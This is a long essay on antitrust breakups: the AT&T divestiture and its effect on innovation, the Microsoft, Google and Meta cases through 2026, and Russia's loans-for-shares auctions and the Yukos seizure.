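By 1974 the Bell System employed a million people, and its revenue equaled 1.7 percent of US economic output. It had more than 85 percent of local service, 85 percent of long distance and 82 percent of the telephone equipment market, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022).

FCC commissioners and staff told Kauper that AT&T was "unregulatable" and that the only people who fully understood the company worked for it. His division had few economists and struggled to hire outside ones because so many had ties to Bell Labs.

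Kauper had promised AT&T's lawyers a hearing before any decision to sue. On November 20, 1974, they met the attorney general, William Saxbe, and asked what concerned him. Saxbe told them he intended to sue, which surprised Kauper as much as it did them. The government filed the case that afternoon.

The complaint accused AT&T of using its local monopoly to keep competitors out of long distance and equipment. Competition was possible in both businesses, but every competitor needed Bell's local wires. State regulators limited what Bell could earn from those wires, so it had a reason to seek profits elsewhere. It could give competitors poor connections or use revenue from local callers to subsidize its prices in competitive markets.

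Watzinger and Schnitzer call it debatable whether AT&T had this incentive, since the FCC was supposed to prevent such behavior. But two former heads of the FCC bureau that regulated AT&T testified that the commission had never been able to enforce the rules against it.

AT&T's best defense was that its competitors were "creamskimming", or serving only the busy routes between big cities and leaving it with the others. AT&T charged similar rates for calls of similar length everywhere, so the busy routes helped to pay for thinly used ones. Creamskimming was therefore a real problem for a company with a duty to serve everyone. Greene answered that the FCC had clearly begun to favor competition by the mid-1970s and had never directly prohibited AT&T from pricing each route by its cost. AT&T had instead used its local lines to keep competitors out.

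### The Pentagon's objection

The trial began in January 1981, just before Ronald Reagan became president. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted the Justice Department to drop the case. A Pentagon study argued that the armed forces needed the Bell System to remain a regulated monopoly, because a single company could plan the network and repair it quickly after an attack.

AT&T offered the study as evidence, so Greene held a hearing on how the Pentagon had produced it. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (Greene, 1981), he found that the Pentagon had relied on AT&T for nearly all the technical content, and that nobody at the responsible agency seemed able to check it. AT&T was also the only private company to review the draft. Greene criticized the Pentagon staff for helping the defendant in the government's own lawsuit. But he admitted the study, with less weight, because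 the Pentagon had sincerely held the view it expressed since at least 1956.

The new head of the Antitrust Division was William Baxter, a Stanford law professor. His two superiors had withdrawn from the case because of conflicts of interest, according to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*. The Pentagon and the White House pressed him to settle, but he said he would litigate "to the eyeballs". Baxter was worried about AT&T's combination of a regulated monopoly and competitive businesses under one owner, but he did not oppose large companies in general. On the day he settled with AT&T, he dropped the government's long-running case against IBM because he found the evidence "flimsy", according to *AT&T and IBM*.

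Greene kept the case moving when others wanted to stop it. He made the two sides agree on every uncontested fact before the trial, and in July 1981 he refused to wait for Congress to pass a telephone bill. In September he rejected AT&T's motion to dismiss in what Kauper calls a strongly worded opinion. AT&T could expect to lose, and a judgment against it would have helped competitors suing it for damages. By the end of the year its directors had authorized settlement talks.

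### How the settlement worked

The parties announced their agreement on January 8, 1982. They filed it in New Jersey as a modification of the 1956 decree and argued that this exempted it from the Tunney Act. Congress had passed that law in 1974 to make judges review antitrust settlements in public, partly because of how the 1956 decree had come about. Greene called the argument "disingenuous", and the parties accepted a full review. He received more than 600 comments and approved the settlement in August 1982 on the condition that the parties change ten points.

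| Part of the Bell System | What happened on January 1, 1984 |
|---|---|
| Local service | AT&T's 22 local companies became independent under seven regional companies. |
| Long distance | AT&T kept it. The regional companies had to phase in equal connections for its competitors by September 1986. |
| Western Electric and Bell Labs | AT&T kept both, and the regional companies could not make equipment. |
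| Yellow Pages directories | The regional companies got them, at Greene's insistence, to help keep local rates down. |
| Computers | AT&T could enter the business, because the settlement canceled the 1956 restrictions. |
| Electronic publishing | AT&T had to stay out for at least seven years, so that it could not dominate the news carried on its own lines. |

AT&T's shareholders kept their AT&T shares and received one share in each regional company for every ten they owned. As with Standard Oil in 1911, nobody had to buy the separated companies, and the same people kept the network running. Dividing the equipment was harder because many buildings and switches handled both local and long-distance calls. AT&T wanted to allocate these by "reasonable" criteria. Greene gave each one to the side that used it more, because he feared that AT&T would otherwise keep the best equipment.

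Local and long-distance service now had different owners. A regional company had no long-distance business to protect, so it gained nothing by giving MCI a bad connection. This is why Greene preferred a breakup to a list of prohibited practices. Over thirty years, AT&T had tended to find new ways to obstruct competitors whenever a regulator or court stopped an old one, and enforcing a list would have required his court to act as a second regulator alongside the FCC.

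Greene still became something of a regulator. The Justice Department had promised to report every three years on whether the regional companies still needed limits on their business. In 1987 several parties asked him to lift all the limits, and an opinion by Judge Stephen Williams shows that the resulting litigation was still before the appeals court in 1993.

### Innovation after the breakup

Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents by American inventors in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the breakup, patents in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent relative to the others, or about 1,065 additional patents a year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 31 percent, so it is clearer that patenting increased than by how much. Research spending in the industry also rose sharply.

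This increase came from companies other than Bell's successors. The successors' own patents fell by about 107 a year, or 24 percent, compared with a weighted combination of other companies chosen to resemble Bell before the breakup, though the number of their most important inventions did not fall. The other companies also explored a wider range of ideas. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that the number of the patent office's narrowest telecommunications categories receiving at least one patent in a year was 8.9 percent higher than would be expected from the comparison fields.

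The equipment market changed as the theory predicted. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. Between 1982 and 1987 the number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403.

Digital switches, fiber-optic cable and mobile phones were arriving in the same years, and the comparison with similar technologies may not fully remove their effect. The FCC had also begun to open these markets before 1984. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested for changes in regulation and patent law and still found an effect from the breakup. The 1956 result makes their explanation more convincing. Free patents had not helped inventors in telecommunications while Bell controlled the local companies, and inventions there increased after that control ended.

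### What the later mergers undid

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the decree and let the regional companies offer long distance once they had opened their local networks to competitors. They soon began buying one another. Southwestern Bell, by then called SBC, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. In 2005 it bought AT&T and took its name, and in 2006 it bought BellSouth. Bell Atlantic bought Nynex, merged with the independent company GTE to form Verizon, and bought MCI in 2006. The Justice Department sued over the GTE merger in 1999 and settled when the companies agreed to sell overlapping mobile businesses. The department's *Memorandum of Plaintiff United States in Support of Joint Motion to Modify* (2011) summarizes the case.

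By the end of 2006, one company owned four of the seven regional companies, another owned two, and both also sold long distance. Mergers had reversed the separation of local and long-distance service at the center of the 1982 settlement.

The two new giants did not restore the old monopoly. AT&T had spun off Western Electric's business and most of Bell Labs as Lucent in 1996, so both companies bought their equipment from outside suppliers. Customers could still plug in any approved device. The two companies competed for mobile customers across the country, and cable companies had started to sell telephone service over their own wires. Local telephone lines were therefore no longer the only way to reach a customer, although many homes still had only one or two choices for a fixed connection.

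### Was the old system better?

Kauper concedes that the United States probably had the best telephone system in the world in 1974. The system's defenders argued that one company could plan the whole network, keep local service cheap and pay for research that competitors would cut. Many customers liked having a single company to call when something broke, and the breakup confused them for a while.

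Some of these fears came true. Local bills rose after 1984 while long-distance prices fell sharply. But regulators caused much of this by moving part of the cost of local lines from long-distance rates to a fixed monthly charge. The change hurt households that made few long-distance calls and helped those that made many. Greene had pointed out that regulators could keep using long-distance revenue to subsidize local service.

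The breakup's effect on Bell Labs, whose researchers' work has earned nine Nobel Prizes, is harder to judge. Greene left it with AT&T because he accepted that its scientists benefited from working closely with a manufacturer and a telephone network. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that its important patents did not decline, but patents are a poor measure of basic physics. A monopoly with guaranteed revenue could pay for research that might take decades to be useful, and a company facing competitors had less reason to.

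On security, Greene noted that the Pentagon had increasingly relied on its own networks and on companies other than AT&T, a point former defense officials had made as witnesses for AT&T. He also required the reorganization plan to specify how the regional companies would staff and fund a single office to coordinate them in an emergency. The Pentagon's case weakened further in January 1990, when a software error spread through AT&T's long-distance switches and blocked about half of its customers' calls for nine hours. Callers who knew the access codes could still get through on MCI or Sprint.

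## Microsoft, Google and Meta in court, 1998–2026

The Bell System had kept rivals out through its local wires. Microsoft was protected instead by the tens of thousands of programs that ran only on Windows, though anyone could legally write a competing operating system. On May 18, 1998, the Justice Department and 20 states sued the company under the Sherman Act.

### Network effects and the applications barrier

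A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. With telephones and social networks the effect is direct, because each new user is someone else to call or follow. With an operating system, the effect works through software developers.

If a program costs $1 million to write for each operating system, and 1 percent of the system's users buy it for $10, the system needs 10 million users for the developer to break even. A version for a system with 200 million users would bring in $20 million, while a version for a new system with 5 million users would bring in $500,000, half its cost. Developers therefore skip the new system, and customers avoid it because it has so few programs.

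The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, called this the "applications barrier to entry". Windows had at least 95 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible computers, and more than 70,000 programs ran on it. IBM had spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers to its rival system, OS/2 Warp, which ran about 2,500 programs at its peak.

### The campaign against Netscape and Java

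Netscape's Navigator, the leading web browser, and Java, a programming language from Sun Microsystems, threatened to remove the barrier without replacing Windows. Both were middleware, software that runs on top of an operating system and can itself run other programs. A developer could write one version of a program for Navigator or Java and reach users of any operating system. In 1995 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, warned his staff that Netscape might "commoditize the underlying operating system".

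In his findings of fact, issued on November 5, 1999, Jackson described how Microsoft responded. It gave away its browser, Internet Explorer, and mixed its code into Windows. Its licenses prohibited computer makers from removing the Internet Explorer icon. Microsoft gave America Online a place on the Windows desktop, and in return America Online agreed to ship rival browsers to at most a small share of its subscribers. Microsoft threatened to stop making Office for Apple's computers unless Apple favored Internet Explorer. It also gave Java developers tools that produced programs that ran properly only on Windows, and misled the developers about this limitation.

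Navigator's share of browser use fell from about 80 percent in 1996 to about half in 1998. Microsoft argued that customers had gained a good free browser, and Jackson agreed that its entry had made browsers better and cheaper. But he found that many of the restrictions served only to protect Windows.

### The breakup order and the appeal

After settlement talks failed, Jackson ruled in April 2000 that Microsoft had broken the law. On June 7 he ordered it to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for everything else. The second would have had reason to sell Office for rival operating systems, which would have weakened the applications barrier. Jackson suspended the breakup until the appeals were over.

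The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled unanimously on June 28, 2001. It upheld the central charge, that Microsoft had illegally maintained its Windows monopoly. It rejected the charge that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers, because the government had not properly defined a browser market. It sent the charge of illegally tying the browser to Windows back for a new trial under the rule of reason, and it threw out the order to break up the company.

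The court rejected the remedy because Jackson had refused to hold a hearing on disputed facts about it, had barely explained his choice, and had based it on charges that had now partly failed.

The judges also applied two standards of causation. To find Microsoft liable, they asked only whether its conduct was reasonably capable of helping to preserve the monopoly. They chose this lower standard because nobody could reconstruct how Navigator and Java would have developed if Microsoft had left them alone, and they did not want a company to benefit from crushing its rivals early. For a breakup, they wanted clearer evidence that the conduct had significantly contributed to the monopoly. Jackson himself had found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would already have brought real competition to operating systems. The higher standard protects owners from losing a business they built lawfully,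 but it makes a breakup hardest to obtain when a company eliminates a threat before anyone can tell how serious it was.

Jackson's behavior further hurt the government's case. During the case he had secretly given interviews to reporters, who agreed not to publish them until he had ruled. He compared Gates to Napoleon and Microsoft's executives to members of a drug gang. The appeals court called his breaches of judicial ethics "deliberate, repeated, egregious, and flagrant" and gave the case to another judge. But it found no evidence of actual bias, so it left his findings of fact in place.

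### The settlement of 2001

By then George W. Bush had replaced Bill Clinton as president. On September 6, 2001, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek a breakup and would drop the tying charge. It settled with Microsoft on November 2. Half of the 18 states still in the case joined the settlement, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered the final judgment a year later.

The consent decree let computer makers hide Microsoft's middleware and install rival products, and prohibited Microsoft from punishing them for it. Microsoft had to offer the 20 largest makers uniform license terms. It also had to disclose the Windows interfaces that its own middleware used, and license the protocols that Windows used to communicate with servers. A three-member technical committee monitored compliance. The decree was to last five years, but parts of it ran until May 2011 because Microsoft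 was so slow to produce usable documentation for the protocols.

The change of administration probably made the settlement terms milder, but it does not by itself explain why Microsoft was not broken up. After the appeal, any government would have needed a new hearing and better evidence of causation to break it up. Nine states and the District of Columbia, which did not answer to Bush, rejected the settlement but did not ask for a breakup. They wanted Microsoft to publish Internet Explorer's code and to let other companies adapt Office for rival operating systems. Kollar-Kotelly rejected nearly all of this, and the D.C. Circuit upheld her judgment in 2004.

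### Europe's fines and orders

The European Commission can decide competition cases itself, subject to appeal. In March 2004 it fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to sell a version of Windows without its media player. It also ordered Microsoft to give makers of rival server software the information they needed to make their products work with Windows. Microsoft sold the version without the media player at the same price as the full one, and by 2006 customers had bought fewer than 2,000 copies.

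The order on servers achieved more, but only after Europe's second-highest court upheld it in 2007. The volunteers who wrote Samba, a free program that lets other systems share files with Windows, then obtained the documentation they needed. The Commission also fined Microsoft for complying late, and in 2013 fined it another €561 million for failing to show about 15 million users the browser menu it had promised. The fines came to about €2.2 billion after appeals, whereas the American government had collected none.

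The browser menu probably had little effect, since Google's Chrome also overtook Internet Explorer in countries where Microsoft never had to show the menu.

### Did the case make room for Google?

Google became a company in September 1998, a month before the Microsoft trial began. In the early 2000s most people reached it through Internet Explorer, which by then accounted for more than 90 percent of browser use. Some supporters of the case believe Microsoft would have used the browser to steer people to its own search engine without the case.

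Some direct evidence supports this view. In 2007 Google complained that Windows Vista favored Microsoft's tool for searching a computer's files, and Microsoft agreed to changes under the decree. Gates said in 2019 that the lawsuit had distracted him and that without it Microsoft's phone software would have beaten Google's Android, though this also gives him a flattering excuse for losing.

Much of the evidence suggests that the antitrust case against Microsoft did little to help Google. A search engine runs on its owner's servers, so Google did not need the access to Windows that Netscape had needed. Microsoft relied on other companies' search technology until about 2005, so for years it had no engine of its own to favor. When it added a search box to Internet Explorer 7, the officials enforcing the decree in the case reviewed the design and accepted it because users could easily change the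 default.

The case probably made Microsoft more cautious, but nobody has shown that Google would have failed without it. The decree did not save the companies the lawsuit was about. America Online had bought Netscape by 1999, and Windows kept more than 90 percent of the desktop operating system market for another decade.

### Google's search monopoly

In October 2020 the Justice Department and 11 states accused Google of protecting its search engine much as Microsoft had protected Windows. Google handled about 90 percent of American searches. It paid Apple, Samsung, wireless carriers and others to make it the default search engine on their devices and browsers. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. Being the default also gave Google more data on which results people want. A search engine with few users has less of this data, so it has trouble improving enough to attract more.

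Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text ads that appear beside results. The government asked him to make Google sell Chrome. Mehta refused in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on September 2, writing that the government had "overreached" because Google had not used Chrome to carry out its illegal restraints. Much like the appeals court in the Microsoft case, he required a close connection between a forced sale and the violation.

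The remedy that Mehta chose has three main parts:

- **Contracts.** Google may not make exclusive deals for search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its AI app, Gemini. It may still pay to be the default, but for no more than a year at a time.
- **Data.** Google must give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how users behave, though not its advertising data.
- **Syndication.** Google must sell these competitors search results and text ads, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they build their own technology.

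Generative AI was a major reason for this restraint. No witness at the 2023 trial had described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in 2025 made it the central issue. Mehta wrote that it "changed the course of this case". Lima-Strong notes in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (2025) that almost nobody foresaw this when the government sued.

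Mehta relied on a forecast. He found that tens of millions of people were using chatbots to look things up, but also that chatbots were "not yet close" to replacing search engines and that no rival had taken market share from Google. He admitted that predicting the future is "not exactly a judge's forte". Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that AI disrupted Google's business while the court was still deliberating. That may be true of search as a whole, but Google also makes one of the leading chatbots, Gemini, which is why Mehta applied the contract rules to it as well.

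He rejected a ban on payments because ending them could have done "crippling" harm to some of the companies that received them. Google's money had led the businesses best placed to promote a rival to defend the arrangement. In September 2026 Motorola told the appeals court that the payments were vital, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*.

### The search appeals

The final judgment lasts six years, and Mehta explained it in a 95-page opinion on December 5, 2025. Google appealed on January 16, 2026. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) gave the company's position that people use Google because they want to. The Justice Department and the states filed their own appeals on February 3 and are asking the D.C. Circuit to consider banning Google's payments for default placement. The states argue that without a ban, Google can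 "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (brief quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend the data and syndication orders during the appeal, but said Google could ask again once a competitor was ready to use them. Eight months after the judgment's data-sharing rules took effect, the two sides were still arguing over how to carry out the remedy. They asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the appeals as early as December 9, 2026. The court had not set a date when the government filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on October 21.

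In a passage quoted by MLex, a legal news service, Mehta said he would reconsider imposing a payment ban if his remedies did not substantially restore competition.

### The advertising technology case

The government's second case against Google concerns the ads on other companies' websites. A publisher such as a newspaper uses a program called an ad server to manage its advertising space and offer it to advertisers through an auction exchange. Google owns the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized both markets and tied the two products by requiring publishers to use DFP if they wanted real-time bids from AdX's advertisers.

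The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that decides DFP's auctions and perhaps later sell the rest of DFP. It warned that Google could otherwise manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect" (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). Google answered that the exchange handles 55 million requests a second and could not be safely transferred to a new owner.

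On September 2, 2026, Brinkema rejected all three proposals. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her opinion that a forced sale was "neither realistic nor needed". Google must instead make AdX and DFP work with rival products, including Prebid, a free auction system that many publishers use. It must also share auction data and accept a monitor.

Speed was part of her reasoning. During closing arguments in November 2025, she said that conduct rules could begin during an appeal, whereas a sale probably could not, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. She also wrote that AI might overtake a long effort to break up the business. The choice makes sense if the rules work, but they leave Google with a reason to favor its own products, the kind of incentive that the AT&T breakup removed.

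Conduct rules have not been especially fast, either. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 41-page draft judgment that the two sides filed on October 2, which was full of competing passages in brackets. The sides disagreed about deadlines, the monitor's powers and how soon publishers outside the United States would benefit. Brinkema had not signed a judgment by October 6. Her opinion allows 15 months to put the remedies in place, so the work may continue into 2028.

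The Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling a significant victory. Google did make concessions during the remedies phase, including a promise that its tool for advertisers would not bid in discriminatory ways. The European Commission had fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over similar conduct. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, contrasts Brinkema's ruling with the Commission's position that only selling part of the business would solve the problem.

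Google plans to challenge the finding that it broke the law. In late October, publishers seeking damages from Google in New York urged a judge there not to let Google's appeal delay their trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

### The FTC loses against Meta

The Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook, now called Meta, on December 9, 2020. It accused the company of buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove future competitors, and asked the court to make Facebook sell both. The commission had reviewed both purchases at the time and let them go ahead.

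Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in June 2021 because it barely supported the claim that Facebook had a monopoly. He allowed an amended version the following January, and the trial began in April 2025. The commission defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which excluded TikTok and YouTube and left Meta competing only with Snapchat and small apps.

On November 18, 2025, Boasberg ruled for Meta. The commission was asking for an order about the future, so it had to prove that Meta had a monopoly in 2025, regardless of whether it had one in 2012 or 2020. He found that content from friends took up only 17 percent of Americans' time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram. Most of the rest went to videos and posts from strangers, much like those on TikTok. When one of these apps stopped working, many of its users switched to the others.

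This evidence of switching is strong, and better than a guess about future competition. But under the rule, a company that illegally bought a rival could keep it as long as a new competitor appeared before the trial ended, even if the purchase had harmed users for years. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

### How long the cases took

| Case | Complaint | Outcome at trial level | Time | What changed meanwhile |
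|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | May 18, 1998 | Final judgment, November 12, 2002 | 4 years, 6 months | Navigator lost nearly all its remaining users. |
| Google search | October 20, 2020 | Final judgment, December 5, 2025 | 5 years, 1 month | AI chatbots became an alternative way to find information. |
| Google ad technology | January 24, 2023 | Remedy chosen, but judgment unsigned on October 6, 2026 | More than 3 years, 8 months | Publishers began to worry about losing readers to AI answers. |
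| Meta | December 9, 2020 | Ruling for Meta, November 18, 2025 | 4 years, 11 months | TikTok grew, and Meta's apps came to resemble it. |

Appeals add to these times. The last appeal in the Microsoft case ended six years after the complaint. The D.C. Circuit takes about a year from the notice of appeal to a decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). An appeal ruling in the Google search case would therefore come in early 2027 at the earliest, more than six years after the complaint.

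Courts have not become much slower, although MLex compares Mehta's pace unfavorably with that of the judge who oversaw the AT&T breakup. The AT&T case took more than seven years from complaint to approved settlement, and the Standard Oil suit took four and a half. The difference is that kerosene refineries and telephone wires were still the source of power when those cases ended, whereas browsers, search and social media all changed during the trials about them.

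Most of the delay occurs outside the courtroom. The trial on Google's liability in the search case lasted nine weeks, but it began almost three years after the complaint. Mehta then took about nine months after the testimony to rule and another 16 to complete the remedy. A court can move faster. Jackson began the Microsoft trial five months after the complaint and ordered a breakup within 25 months. But he saved some time by skipping the hearing on remedies, and repairing that mistake took another 29 months.

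Delay can also change who runs a case. The search suit began under Donald Trump, continued under Joe Biden and reached its remedy under Trump again. The government sought the sale of Chrome throughout the remedies trial, so a new administration does not always abandon a breakup. But the lead government lawyers in both Google cases left or announced their departure on the same day in April 2026, according to Law360's *United States, et al. v. Google LLC*. At the time, one case was on appeal and the other was awaiting its remedy.

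Investors have not treated the outcomes as a serious loss. In the year after the search remedy, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose 45 percent, adding $1.3 trillion to the company's value. Enthusiasm for AI explains much of the rise, so the share price is a poor measure of how strict the remedy was. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failures in three recent attempts by the two federal agencies to break up a large technology company. Amazon and Apple still face monopolization trials.

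## Russia's oligarchs and China's technology companies, 2000–2026

The US government sued Google over search in 2020 and is still arguing about the remedy. Russia moved much faster against Yukos, its largest private oil producer. Police arrested the main owner in October 2003, and the state auctioned off the company's core unit fourteen months later. China took ten days to stop what would have been the largest share offering in history, by the financial technology company Ant Group. Neither Russia nor China had to convince an independent judge first, which let them act quickly but also makes it hard to tell whether they reclaimed power for the public or gave more of it to the ruler.

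### Loans for shares

Russia gave away or sold much of its state industry in the 1990s. The most notorious sales were the "loans for shares" auctions, which Treisman (2010) reexamines in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*. In late 1995 the government auctioned the right to lend it money, and each winning lender received a block of shares in a state company to manage as collateral. If the government had not repaid by September 1996, the lender could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit. The government never repaid, and the lenders mostly sold the shares to themselves. They acquired stakes in twelve companies for loans of about $800 million.

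The bank organizing an auction often won it through a front company, with a bid just above the minimum. When the oil company Surgutneftegaz held its auction in a remote Siberian town, the local airport closed for the day and the company's pension fund won. The Moscow Times' *Auctions End on Contentious Note* reports that three rival banks complained of rigging after the Yukos auction.

Treisman compares what the state received for the larger stakes with their stock market value in October 1995:

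| Company | Stake | Buyer | State received | Market value | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | 45% | Mikhail Khodorkovsky's group | $160 million | $291 million | 45% |
| Sibneft | 51% | Boris Berezovsky's group | $107 million | $128 million | 16% |
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | Vladimir Potanin's group | $230 million | $264 million | 13% |
| Surgutneftegaz | 40% | Its own managers | $88 million | $288 million | 69% |
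| LUKoil | 5% | Its own managers | $41 million | $383 million | 89% |

The largest discounts went to Soviet-era managers, not to the outside businessmen whom Russians called oligarchs. Treisman adds that governments elsewhere have sold state companies at an average discount of about 34 percent, and that the buyers in Russia took unusual risks. Gennady Zyuganov, the Communist candidate and the favorite to win the 1996 presidential election, might have canceled the sales. The investor George Soros reportedly told Berezovsky's associate that the Sibneft stake was "worth nothing".

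This is a good defense of the prices, but not of how the auctions were run. A normal discount attracts buyers, but these auctions turned them away. More than once, a disqualified bidder tore open his envelope to show an offer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars higher, though it was not always clear that such bidders had the cash. The rigging also left the new owners politically vulnerable, because many Russians never accepted them as the rightful owners.

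### The 1996 election

In 1996 Berezovsky boasted that he and six other bankers controlled half the Russian economy. Treisman calls this "demonstrable nonsense" and puts their main industrial companies' revenue at about 6 percent of economic output, or perhaps 15 percent on generous assumptions. The bankers' political strength came more from television. Vladimir Gusinsky owned NTV, the main private channel, and Berezovsky had great influence over ORT, the largest channel, although the state owned 51 percent.

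President Boris Yeltsin began 1996 far behind the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, but won the July runoff by about 54 percent to 40. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the privatization program, later said that the Communists would have won without the loans-for-shares deals, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). The timetable suited Yeltsin because businessmen lent the government money before the election but could buy the shares only after it, so they needed him to win.

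But they had plenty of other reasons to fear a Communist president. Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions and still used NTV to support Yeltsin's campaign, so the auctions probably gained Yeltsin little support that he would not have had anyway.

Television may have mattered more. The economists Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied the 1999 parliamentary election, when NTV opposed the government's party. They compared areas that could receive the channel with similar areas that could not, and estimated that access to NTV cut the party's vote by 8.9 percentage points. Nobody can repeat the comparison for 1996, because the state channels were also campaigning for Yeltsin. But the 1999 result shows why Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, would want control of NTV.

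### Gusinsky, Berezovsky and an unwritten bargain

Putin became president in May 2000. In June, police arrested Gusinsky on fraud charges and held him for three days. His television channel, NTV, had criticized the war in Chechnya and mocked Putin in a satirical puppet show. In July, Gusinsky agreed to sell his media group to the media arm of Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, for $300 million. The press minister signed an annex to the contract promising that prosecutors would drop the charges. Gusinsky left Russia and refused to complete the sale, saying he had signed under duress. Gazprom, a large creditor of his group, took over NTV in April 2001.

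The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Russia had detained Gusinsky partly to make him sell. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments from restricting rights for a hidden purpose. Such purposes are usually hard to prove, but here an official had put the exchange in writing.

Berezovsky had helped Putin to win power, but they fell out in 2000. In August ORT attacked Putin's slow response to the sinking of the submarine *Kursk*, which killed 118 men. Berezovsky claimed that the Kremlin had threatened him with prison unless he gave up his shares in the channel. An English judge later found him an unreliable witness, so his account needs caution. He did go abroad, however, and sold the shares to his former partner Roman Abramovich, which left the state in full control of ORT.

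In July 2000, Putin met 21 leading businessmen at the Kremlin. According to widely reported accounts, he offered to leave the privatizations alone if the owners stayed out of politics. Nobody published any terms, so owners could not know exactly what counted as politics, and only Putin could decide who had broken the bargain.

### How the state took Yukos

Khodorkovsky gave money to opposition parties, and his allies in parliament resisted higher oil taxes. At a televised meeting in February 2003, he told Putin that a purchase by the state oil company Rosneft looked corrupt. He was also discussing selling a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company. Any of these could have provoked the government, and historians disagree about which mattered most.

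According to the judgment in *Hulley Enterprises Limited v The Russian Federation* (Bright 2026), police arrested Khodorkovsky's partner Platon Lebedev in July 2003 and Khodorkovsky in October. A court sentenced both to nine years in prison in May 2005, and a second set of charges in 2007 led to further long sentences. Putin pardoned Khodorkovsky in December 2013.

From December 2003 the tax authorities demanded more than $24 billion from Yukos for the years 2000 to 2004. Yukos, which had a market value of $32.8 billion in 2003, could not pay. On December 19, 2004, the state auctioned its main production company, Yuganskneftegaz, for $9.37 billion, well below the estimate of a bank the government had hired. The buyer, Baikal Finance Group, was a new company unknown in the oil business. Within days Rosneft bought Baikal. Rosneft's chairman was Igor Sechin, one of Putin's closest aides.

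A court declared Yukos bankrupt in August 2006, and Rosneft and Gazprom acquired nearly all of its remaining assets. The state needed little new expertise for the seizure because the oil workers stayed and the wells could not be moved.

### A $50 billion award that Russia has not paid

Three holding companies that had owned most of Yukos brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. In July 2014 a tribunal in The Hague found that Russia had unlawfully expropriated them. It concluded that the government's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, not to collect tax.

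But the tribunal also found that Yukos had committed some tax fraud, which contributed to its owners' losses, so it cut the damages by 25 percent. Russia had to pay $39.97 billion to Hulley Enterprises, $8.2 billion to Veteran Petroleum and $1.85 billion to Yukos Universal. Without the deduction, the total would have been about $67 billion. Khodorkovsky gave up his shares in 2004 and is not a party to the award.

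In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had given Yukos too little time to prepare its defense in the first tax case, imposed some penalties unlawfully and enforced its demands too harshly. But it accepted that Yukos had owed tax and did not find enough proof that Russia had used the proceedings to destroy the company. In several judgments it found that Russia had violated Khodorkovsky's rights, but not that a political purpose had been proven. Unlike Gusinsky, he had no document signed by a minister to prove one. In 2014 the court ordered Russia to pay the Yukos shareholders about €1.87 billion, but in 2017 Russia's Constitutional Court held that the government did not have to pay.

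Russia fought the $50 billion award in the Dutch courts for more than a decade. A district court set the award aside in 2016 and an appeals court restored it in 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal on October 17, 2025. By then the sum with interest exceeded $65 billion, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025).

In March 2026 the English High Court rejected nearly all of Russia's objections to enforcing the award, including its claim that the oligarchs had acquired Yukos through bribery in the 1990s. Judge Robert Bright ruled that this would not be a defense even if Russia could prove it, since a lawful investment does not become unlawful because someone paid a bribe to obtain it. He wrote that the case was "not a moral beauty contest". BCLP's *Latest development in the USD 50 billion Yukos saga* (2026) reports that Bright did refuse to enforce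 about $50 million in legal costs, because Russia might have avoided them if its claim that the shareholders had hidden documents was true.

Collecting the money is much harder. Britain has reportedly frozen more than £25 billion in Russian state assets, but Jenner & Block's *The Yukos Saga Continues* doubts that private claimants will receive any of it while Ukraine needs reparations. In March 2026, a Brussels court refused to let two of the shareholders seize Russian assets at Euroclear, the depository that holds most of Russia's frozen reserves. Their appeal was still pending in October, according to the Russian news agency Prime (2026).

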